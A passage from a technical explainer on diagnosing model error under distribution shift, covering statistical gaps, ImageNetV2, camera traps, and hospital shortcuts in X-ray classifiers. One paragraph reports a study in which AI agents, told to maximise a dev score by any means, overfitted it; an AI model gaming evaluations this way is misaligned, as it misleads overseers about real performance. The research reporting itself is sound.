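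Low error on target examples used in training is weak evidence, though, because a large network can memorise a few hundred photos. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, uses a stronger test where it has enough data. It compares a model trained on the original data with one trained after part of that data is replaced with target examples, using the same separate target examples to test both. One of its tasks is finding wheat heads in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 63.3% when target images were included in training. Denser wheat in some regions makes the heads harder to find, but it cannot explain this difference because both models were tested on the same regions.

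*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) ran a similar check and found almost no change. The study built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A standard network's accuracy is 8 to 9 points lower on the new test set than on the original. Adding 1,010 of the new images to the training set raised one model's accuracy on the remaining 1,011 from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. The study takes this as further evidence that the two test sets do not differ greatly in distribution. This evidence is limited because the added images made up only 2% of the training data and the accuracy on 1,011 images has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way.

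Human error also varies from person to person. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which describes a photo-labelling contest with 1,000 categories, one annotator had an error of 5.1% and another 12.0%. The same people should therefore label both source and target examples. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues did this with five trained people in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). The five were equally accurate on the contest's original images and on ImageNetV2, a later test set built by the same procedure, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2.

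Human error is a poor guide for tasks such as predicting employment from census records. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead uses some labelled target data to separate the effect of harder data from that of different data statistically. In its example, a model trained in West Virginia has 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. A second classifier is trained to tell which state a record comes from, and the records it cannot assign to either state get the most weight because they are common in both. Comparing errors on these shared records and on the rest splits the drop in accuracy into three parts: more of the familiar but difficult cases, a changed relation between inputs and label, and unfamiliar cases. Reweighting the existing data may be enough for the first part, but the other two usually require new data.

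### How large a gap has to be

All these error rates come from samples. If a model gets a share p of n independent examples wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a 10% error on 500 dev examples, that is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points, so the true error probably lies between 7.4% and 12.6%. A gap between two separate sets has sampling error from both:

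standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

A reasonable rule is to treat a gap as real if it is more than twice this figure. With 500 examples in each set, the rise from 1.5% to 10% is 8.5 points, well above the margin of 2.8. The rise from 11% to 12% is within its margin of 4 points and could well be chance. Each set would need about 7,800 examples to bring that margin down to one point.

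Requiring that the two intervals not overlap is too strict. Error rates of 10% and 14.5% on 500 examples each have overlapping intervals, but the gap of 4.5 points is larger than the 4.1-point margin of error for the difference.

The formula assumes independent examples, but 500 brain scan slices, at about 13 per patient, come from only 38 patients. If the model tends to get all of a patient's slices right or all of them wrong, the margin on a 10% error could be as wide as 9.5 points. Li and Oluwadare allowed for this in their tumour study by resampling patients instead of slices. They drew 5,000 random samples of patients with replacement, kept all the slices of each patient drawn, and recalculated the difference for each sample. They took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

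Retraining the same model can also change the gap between source and target accuracy. On Camelyon17, a task in *WILDS* that tests models on tissue images from a new hospital, average accuracy fell from 93.2% on source data to 70.3% on the target, but the standard deviations across training runs were 5.2 and 6.4 points. A team comparing two designs with one run each could easily mistake this variation for a smaller mismatch.

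Ng notes that most teams skip significance tests, and he rarely finds them useful for measuring interim progress. Skipping them is sensible when choosing between two small changes to a model, but a standard error is worth calculating when a team will use the gap to decide whether to spend months collecting data.

### Gaps that mislead

A large gap can be real without being caused by a change in the population. The simplest other cause is a fault in the data pipeline, such as a feature recorded in the wrong units after deployment. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish such faults from population changes, since both can produce the same shift in the inputs. A fault needs to be repaired, so it is worth ruling out before collecting new data.

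A training-dev set that shares patients with the training set hides overfitting. In Li and Oluwadare's study, one network had a balanced error of 1.8% with shuffled slices and 6.1% with patients kept apart. If its training error were 0.5% and its error at another hospital 15%, a team using the shuffled training-dev set would find 1.3 points of overfitting and 13.2 of mismatch. With whole patients held out, it would find 5.6 and 8.9. Shuffling would thus count 4.3 points of overfitting as mismatch, so the training-dev set needs the same split by patient as the test set.

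Noisier labels in the target data raise the dev error even if the model is right equally often. Suppose a model for a yes-or-no task is truly wrong 5% of the time on both source and target data. If 1% of source labels and 8% of target labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, the measured errors are 5.9% and 12.2%. More training data would not close that gap. *WILDS* describes a likely real case, in which models used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a person had a weapon. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and locations, and training models specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not help. *WILDS* suggests the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

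Wrong labels can account for part of a model's measured error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a complete relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. One standard network missed a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, so about 7 points of its 25% error came from the labels. Among images that all 66 classifiers missed, 61% had wrong labels. Someone who reads only the model's errors will therefore overestimate how many labels are wrong, and should relabel a random sample from both sets to compare their label quality.

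An image can also have several correct labels when the test accepts only one. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute a substantial part of the drop on ImageNetV2 to such images. Multiple correct labels probably don't explain the whole drop, because Shankar and colleagues had people annotate the images with multiple labels and still found a drop for every model.

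A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source data but not reliably in the target. A model that relies on one passes the training-dev check, because the training-dev set contains the same shortcut. Only held-out data from the target can reveal the problem. *WILDS* cites earlier research in which models with similar source accuracy differed widely on shifted data. A training-dev set is a poor basis for choosing between such models, because they score about the same on it. However, *WILDS*'s own repeated runs varied only slightly more on the target than on the source.

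In Ng's example, the way a team splits its data changes the diagnosis. The team trains a car detector on 100,000 synthetic images from a video game with only about 20 car designs. A random training-dev set contains the same 20 designs, so the model does well on it but fails on real streets, which looks like data mismatch. If the team held out all images of five designs, much of the same failure might appear as overfitting. In either case the team needs more designs, and another 100,000 images of the same 20 would not help.

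### When the test error is higher than the dev error

A drop in performance from dev to test has different causes, because the model trained on neither set. But the team used the dev set to choose the model, so some drop is normal. If 20 models all had a true error of 10% and their mistakes were unrelated, the best of them on 500 dev examples would have an error of about 7.5% there on average, and then about 10% on the test set. Real models share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

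A larger drop has three possible causes, which Ng lists for the cat app's four markets: the team has overfitted the dev set, the test set is harder, or the test set is merely different. When the dev and test sets have different distributions, fresh examples from the dev distribution can show whether overfitting is the cause. If error is much higher on the fresh examples than on the old dev set, the team has overfitted the dev set. A similar error means that the drop comes from a difference between the dev and test sets, and comparing human error on each can help show whether the test set is harder.

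Overfitting the dev set does not always lead to a bad choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed published tuning runs, leaving out those in which tuning had barely improved the test score. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final settings did at least as well on the test set as any settings that had the best dev score earlier in the run. In about 10%, they did worse on the test set than the first settings tried.

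AI agents can easily try many models, and how much this overfits the dev set seems to depend on their instructions. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models on eight datasets and found little overfitting in ordinary use. When the agents had access to the dev data and were told to maximise the dev score by any means, the dev result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The excess disappeared when a fresh agent, without the dev data, rebuilt the models from a short description. Rebuilding models this way is another way to check for overfitting when no fresh examples are available.

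Noise in the evaluation can also look like overfitting. Earlier work on AI agents in machine-learning competitions found that choosing the final entry by test score instead of dev score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 points. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) fixed the data splits, hid the labels from the agents and used separate sets for the search and the final choice. Performance then kept improving with longer searches, and the researchers concluded that the supposed overfitting had come mostly from noisy evaluation, such as bugs and changing random splits. Using a separate set for the final choice has a drawback when data are scarce, and Schneider and colleagues cite a large study in which it made the chosen models worse.

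Ng suggests that a team with a large dev set inspect only part of it by hand, so that it can detect overfitting early. If scores improve much faster on the inspected part than on the rest, the team has begun to overfit that part. If test scores are instead lower than dev scores because the two sets differ, the team should redraw both from the target distribution. It will need new test examples for the final estimate if it has used the old ones to investigate.

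## Image recognition: accuracy drops on rebuilt test sets and in new places

For about a decade, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same few public test sets, so some of the rise in scores could have come from overfitting to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They copied the original procedures as closely as they could, so a model should have scored about the same on both, but every model they tested scored lower on the new sets.

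### Building the new test sets

For ImageNet, the team ran the original search queries on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They kept only photos uploaded at around the same time as the originals, because objects such as cars and mobile phones have changed since. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then picked the photos that showed a given category from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each photo, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The team mixed original test images into the grids to measure the selection frequency of old and new images in the same way.

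For each category, the team sampled ten new photos whose selection frequencies had roughly the same spread as those of the original images, then removed wrongly labelled photos by hand. The resulting 10,000 photos make up ImageNetV2. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two members labelled them using the original instructions.

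Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

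A more lenient measure counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. On this measure, the top model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet contest had scored 89% on the original images, so the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

### Overfitting, a different distribution or bad luck

Write S for the original test set, D for the distribution it came from, and S′ and D′ for the new ones. If L is a model's error, the rise in error splits into three parts:

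L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] (adaptivity gap)
+ [L(D′) − L(D)] (distribution gap)
+ [L(S′) − L(D′)] (sampling gap)

The adaptivity gap is overfitting to the original test set through repeated use. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. The sampling gap, which Recht and colleagues call the "generalization gap," is the effect of chance in drawing the new set. Chance cannot explain drops of 11 points, because with 10,000 photos even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most 2 points either way.

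The other two gaps can't be separated for a single model, since nobody knows its error on the whole of D. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models from different years. Later models had come out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If that tuning had produced much of their advantage, they should have lost more of it on new images. In fact they lost slightly less. Across the ImageNet models, a straight line fits the results well:

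new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 60% accuracy on the original set would get about 46.4% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 68.6%. A 20-point gain on the old images therefore corresponded to a gain of about 22 points on the new ones. The slope for CIFAR-10 was 1.69, even though researchers had probably tuned more heavily on that dataset because it is small and needs little compute. The rankings also barely changed, so anyone who had chosen a model by its original score would still have had one of the best on the new set.

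This is good evidence against overfitting that grew over the years. It can't rule out overfitting that causes about the same accuracy drop in every model, because a constant drop would not change the slope or the rankings. Testing for that would require images drawn from D itself, such as a hidden random part of the original collection, and Recht and colleagues knew of none. They also could not explain why so much reuse had done so little harm. The networks may have been too similar for tuning to exploit chance differences between them.

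### Three ways to pick the photos

That left the distribution gap as the most likely explanation. To test how much photo selection mattered, Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pool, also with hand-checked labels. They compared average accuracy on each with accuracy on the original set.

| Rule for choosing ten photos per category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
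|---|---|---|
| Match the spread of selection frequencies in the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take photos that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the photos that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the accuracy range among all the convolutional networks published after AlexNet. So an ImageNet score depends heavily on how readily people recognised the category in each photo, not only on whether the label is right.

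Accuracy was almost 12 points lower on the matched photos than on the original images, even though the matched photos had a slightly higher average selection frequency (0.73 versus 0.71). By that measure, they should have been no harder.

### Why the matched set did not match

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a photo. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr pool contained many poor matches. If a photo from each source scores 0.75, the Flickr photo's true selection frequency is probably lower, because its score is more likely to have been raised by chance.

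They illustrate this with two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and "matches" the piles by keeping only the fair coins that came up heads every time. Both piles now have the same recorded results, but the coins kept from the second pile are still fair, which only new flips would reveal.

A simple model shows how much noise might matter. Suppose true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and those of the original images follow one with parameters α + 1 and β. If n workers judge each photo, the matched set has the distribution

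n/(n + α + β) × original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr pool

With α = β = 2 and ten workers judging each photo, 29% of the matched set is in effect drawn from the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%. These parameters are illustrative, but the same tendency appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per photo instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

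They then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new photos were harder to recognise after all. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the new measurements cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgments per image are still noisy, and a statistical model of the remaining noise reduced the gap to 3.6 ± 1.5 points, while another correction method gave 4.6. More of the gap might come from differences between workers, which the model leaves out, or from the original images having passed two rounds of selection, years apart.

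The 8 points that the correction explains are still a real loss of accuracy, because the models did worse on photos that fewer people selected. But the correction changes how to interpret that loss. Recht and colleagues had seemed to show a large failure on nearly identical data, and the old and new photos turned out to be less alike than their measurements suggested. Overfitting to the old test set can account for at most the remaining 3.6 points or so, unless some other difference made the new photos easier.

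The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which fell from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09 for the models in this analysis. Later models therefore no longer clearly lose less accuracy than earlier ones. But heavy overfitting would mostly produce slopes below this interval. The slope would have been about 0.75, for example, if a quarter of the gains on the original images had been spurious and nothing else had affected it.

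Anyone who builds a matched test set can make the same mistake. Suppose a team matches patients from two hospitals on a single blood-pressure reading, and patients at one hospital generally have lower blood pressure. The patients the team selects from that hospital will include many whose reading that day happened to be higher than usual for them. The same readings can't reveal this problem, so the team needs to measure the patients again after selecting them. Even groups that match well on one variable can differ on others.

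### Current models on both sets

Recent models still do worse on the rebuilt set, but the gap is smaller. Guo tested 36 models. Some were image–text models, which learn from pictures paired with text and can name ImageNet categories without training on its labels. The others were pretrained on very large image collections. The 36 models averaged 79% on the original images and 72% on ImageNetV2, while ResNet-50, an older standard network, fell from 76% to 63%. The 2019 formula predicts 67.5% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 79% on the original set, so the newer models do 4 to 5 points better than the old trend. Broader training data is a likely reason, though training collections of that size may also contain some of the test photos.

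Labels complicate any comparison at this level. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) fully relabelled ImageNet in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, and Guo used their new labels to find wrong ones. They scored current models twice on the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet category, first with the old labels and then with the new ones, which accept any category that annotators marked in the image.

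| Model | Accuracy with old labels | Accuracy with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose language model with vision) | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP2 (image–text model) | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| DINOv3 (pretrained on images) | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| EVA-02 (fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels) | 91.3% | 91.4% |

EVA-02's score barely rose under the new labels, even though they are more lenient. This may be because models trained on ImageNet's labels also learn its labelling habits and get credit for reproducing its mistakes. On single-category images whose old label was wrong, EVA-02 gave the correct answer 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%. Part of a very high ImageNet score would probably not carry over to equally easy photos labelled by someone else.

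It is less clear whether wrong labels are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP2 agreed. The shared answer conflicted with the new labels for 4.7% of the original images and with the given labels for 11.2% of the ImageNetV2 images. They attribute the difference to at least 436 wrong labels in ImageNetV2. This assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets, which is doubtful when one set is harder. In the human relabellings that Guo cites, which used similar protocols, annotators instead rejected more of the original labels (15.7%) than of those in ImageNetV2 (11.9%).

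Photos with several valid labels are a more likely cause of part of the gap. Shankar and colleagues, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, estimated from 1,000 images in each set that 30.0% of original images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label. Even if models got all the extra images wrong, this difference of 4.4 points could explain only a few points of the drop.

### Camera traps in new places

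The rebuilt test sets came from the same websites as the originals, and people had chosen every photo because it showed its category clearly. Camera traps are cameras that biologists leave in the wild, where heat or movement triggers them. Their pictures don't come from those websites, and nobody chooses them for clarity. No photographer frames the animal, and each camera stays in one place, so its pictures share a background.

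Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They kept to one region so that the species would stay the same and mainly the surroundings would change. They trained the model on images taken at ten locations on even-numbered days, and tested it at known locations on images from the same cameras on odd-numbered days. Alternating days kept the seasons balanced, since a single cut-off date would have mixed the effect of new places with changes in vegetation and wildlife. They used nine other locations to test the model in new places, and the last location as a dev set for choosing a model that would transfer.

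The classifier was a standard network that had already learned from ImageNet. The table shows its error on single images that contain an animal.

| | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Error more than doubled in both cases. Cropping removes most of the background and cut the gap from 22 points to 11, but error at known locations fell by a similar proportion, so background can't be the whole explanation. A cropped image still shows the animal from a particular angle and in particular light, and some cameras used infrared at night while others used a white flash. Label shift probably played little part, because the mix of species was similar in the two test sets.

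More pictures from the same cameras helped only a little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images per location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimate that a model needs 10,000 training examples of a species to match, at new locations, the error it reaches with 500 at known ones, although the curves behind this estimate fit the data loosely. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference. Beery and colleagues expected many more locations to narrow the gap between known and new ones, but did not test this.

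Detecting animals transferred to new locations much better than identifying their species. A detector, which draws a box around each animal, had an average precision of about 77% at known locations and 71% at new ones. Cameras often take several pictures in a row, and when the researchers used the most confident detection in each burst, both figures were about 85%. A project with little labelled data from new sites could therefore rely on a detector more safely than on a species classifier. *WildIng* (2026) pairs these images with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to study changes of region.

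### Source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found also appears in many other comparisons. *Accuracy on the Line* plots source accuracy against target accuracy for thousands of models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours. A straight line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images from later years.

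These fits use a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point that has that share of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a straight line relating ordinary percentages would eventually stop fitting the data.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of why such lines appear. Give each model a skill s and each image a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on it is

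Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a straight-line function of skill for any test set, so accuracies on two test sets also lie on a straight line. If the new images are harder but equally varied, every model's accuracy drops by the same amount on this scale. ResNet-152's fall from 78.3% to 67.0% is a drop of 0.34. The same drop would take AlexNet from 56.5% to 42.9% and PNASNet from 82.9% to 72.8%. The measured accuracies were 44.0% and 72.2%. The better model loses fewer percentage points, so harder images alone can produce a slope above 1 when accuracies are plotted as ordinary percentages.

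In these experiments, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or adding source data only moved it along the line. These changes can raise target accuracy, but the model still has the drop that the line predicts for its new source score. Where the line holds, a team can reasonably choose between models by their source scores, but it still needs target data to know how well the chosen model works.

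Pretraining on other data sometimes puts models on a different line. On a larger collection of camera-trap pictures, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, and models trained from scratch followed another much more loosely. On satellite images, both kinds followed the same line. *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may help with new camera positions but not with pictures that are all taken from above.

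Faulty labels can also affect whether models fall above or below a line. Guo measured this on ImageNet-Hard, a test set made of images that an earlier image–text model got wrong. Correcting the labels moved 22 image–text models from an average of 3.7 points below the line for ordinary ImageNet models to an average of 2.1 points above it. But the models stayed below the line on the half of the test set where people had made the corrections.

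### When the line breaks down

On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy on the source hospitals barely predicted accuracy at the new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals scored between about 50%, the level of random guessing, and 95% at the new one. Averaging each model design's results over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Much of the shift between hospitals comes from differences in how they stain and scan tissue.

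The relation can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced a reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong labels with a shortcut. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They changed some of the labels at random and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained the networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that did better on the source also did better on the target when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on the target when many were.

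They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, where the shortcut was a link between an image's region and its label. Among networks that fitted every label in a training set containing wrong labels, higher source accuracy again went with lower target accuracy. This reversal required both the wrong labels and the shortcut. When the shortcut was present without wrong labels, source and target accuracy rose together.

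Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to how a network memorises wrong labels. An easy shortcut accounts for most of the correct labels, so the network fits the remaining examples using details irrelevant to the task. It may give each detail only a small weight, which does little harm on source data, but the small errors add up if many of these details change together in the target. For a simple linear classifier, they prove a lower bound on the probability of error after such a shift. The bound rises with the number of irrelevant features the model uses, provided the shift pushes against the model's weights. In their simulations with noisy labels, a larger training set raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, because there were more wrong labels to memorise.

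In this case, the usual cures for overfitting do help with mismatch. Early stopping, smaller networks or stronger regularisation kept the satellite-image networks from fitting every wrong label. Source and target accuracy then rose together again, though less closely than with clean labels. Each label in that experiment had a 50% chance of being corrupted, which is extreme, so a full reversal may be rare in practice.

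A team can check which situation it is in by scoring several of its models on a small labelled sample from the target. With 200 examples, each score has a margin of error of up to 7 points either way. That is precise enough to notice a spread like Camelyon17's, but not to rank models a point or two apart.

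## Medicine: models that use the hospital as a clue to the disease

An X-ray contains clues to which hospital took it, such as the style of its markers and how software processed the image. If one hospital has many more sick patients than another, a network that recognises the hospital can predict the disease fairly well without finding any sign of it in the lungs. A test on held-out patients from the same hospitals cannot expose this shortcut.

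### The pneumonia study

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this on 158,323 chest X-rays in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, the preprint of the pneumonia study cited earlier. Of these X-rays, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing.

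| Training data | AUC on held-out patients, same source | External test | External AUC | P-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | < 0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | 0.58 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | < 0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | 0.27 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | 0.001 |

All five external scores were lower, three significantly. The other two comparisons are inconclusive, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and its confidence intervals are about 0.16 wide.

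Harder images cannot fully explain the drops between NIH and Mount Sinai, because each network did better than the other on images from the site where it was trained. On Mount Sinai's images, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 and the NIH network scored 0.695. On NIH's images, the NIH network scored 0.750 and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.717.

The network trained on data from both hospitals had by far the highest internal score and also the largest drop. It scored 0.931 on a test set that mixed patients from the two hospitals, but when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Those scores were about the same as those of the networks trained on one hospital, so pooling the data had hardly changed how well the network distinguished sick from healthy patients within either hospital.

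For a screening tool, the difference between 0.931 and 0.815 is large. With the alarm threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network cleared 70.6% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the mixed test set, and 28% of its alarms were correct. In Indiana it cleared 23.0%, and 1.3% of its alarms were correct. Much of the drop in correct alarms occurred because pneumonia was rare in the Indiana data. Even if the network had cleared 70.6% there, only about 3% of its alarms would have been correct.

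### How far the hospital alone can go

The mixed test set rewarded recognising the hospital because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. The counts for the full datasets are:

| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 14,515 | 1,353 | 15,868 |
| Without pneumonia | 27,881 | 110,767 | 138,648 |

Mount Sinai therefore supplied a = 91.5% of the positives, and NIH supplied b = 79.9% of the negatives. Imagine a model that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one. To find its AUC, draw one positive and one negative at random. If the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, the model ranks them correctly. If both come from the same hospital, the scores tie, which counts as half. If the positive comes from NIH and the negative from Mount Sinai,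 the model gets the order wrong. So

AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2 = (0.915 + 0.799)/2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues ran this trivial model on their test split, where the proportions are slightly different, and got 0.861. That is higher than either single-hospital network scored on its own hospital's patients.

The same reasoning accounts for nearly all of the 0.931. About 74.8% of the positive–negative pairs in the mixed data combine X-rays from different hospitals, and the hospital alone puts 97.7% of those in the right order. In the other 25.2%, both X-rays come from one hospital. The network's separate scores of 0.805 and 0.733 imply that it ranked about 78.6% of these correctly. A model that used only the hospital for mixed pairs and read the lungs this well for the rest would score

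0.748 × 0.977 + 0.252 × 0.786 ≈ 0.929

This does not prove that the network worked that way, but the pooled score gives no reason to think it had become better at recognizing disease in the lungs.

The network could have recognised the hospital, because a second network trained only to do that correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH's test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital, though. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

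Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient portable X-rays from those taken in its emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers only later discovered that the two departments used machines from different makers, and that the archive stored one maker's images with black and white reversed.

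Some of the difference in prevalence came from labelling. More of Mount Sinai's patients probably did have pneumonia, since most of its X-rays were portable scans of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. But the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. A network that recognised Mount Sinai and used that to predict pneumonia would have been partly predicting the looser labelling standard.

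### Changing only the prevalence

Mount Sinai and NIH differed in many ways, so the first comparisons could not show that prevalence caused the inflated score. To isolate its effect, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals, and made pneumonia equally common in men and women. The "hospital alone" column below applies the formula above to these proportions.

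| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's internal AUC | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, the internal and Indiana scores were almost the same. As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The hospitals, machines and labelling rules were the same in all five datasets, so the rise in the internal score must have come from the link between hospital and disease.

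The evidence that the imbalance made the networks perform worse in Indiana is weaker. The confidence intervals there overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced dataset), and the reported tests compare each network's internal score with its own external score, not the Indiana scores with each other. The imbalance also changed the variety of pneumonia cases. The balanced dataset had about 500 from each hospital, while the most extreme ones had about 990 from one and 10 from the other. A network trained on pneumonia cases almost entirely from one hospital might transfer poorly even if it never used the hospital as a clue.

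Of the three networks trained on natural data, the one trained on both hospitals scored highest in Indiana (0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756), though the intervals again overlapped. Pooling hospitals may well have helped, but it would have been a mistake to expect 0.931 in Indiana. A team can catch this mistake by scoring each hospital separately as well as together and by running the site-only check that Sifat and colleagues recommend, though neither step can estimate the score at a new hospital.

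### COVID-19: sick and healthy patients from different collections

In 2020, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 408 positive images from an online repository, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and NIH's 112,120 X-rays as negatives. They then tested the networks on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

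The networks did very well on held-out images from the original collections but lost half of their predictive performance when tested in Spain. If performance means AUC above 0.5, the score for random guessing, a nearly perfect model would fall to an AUC of about 0.75.

DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. Using a simpler model is a standard remedy for overfitting, but simpler models, including a logistic regression on fixed image features, had just as large a gap. The labels also differed, because the Spanish positives came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

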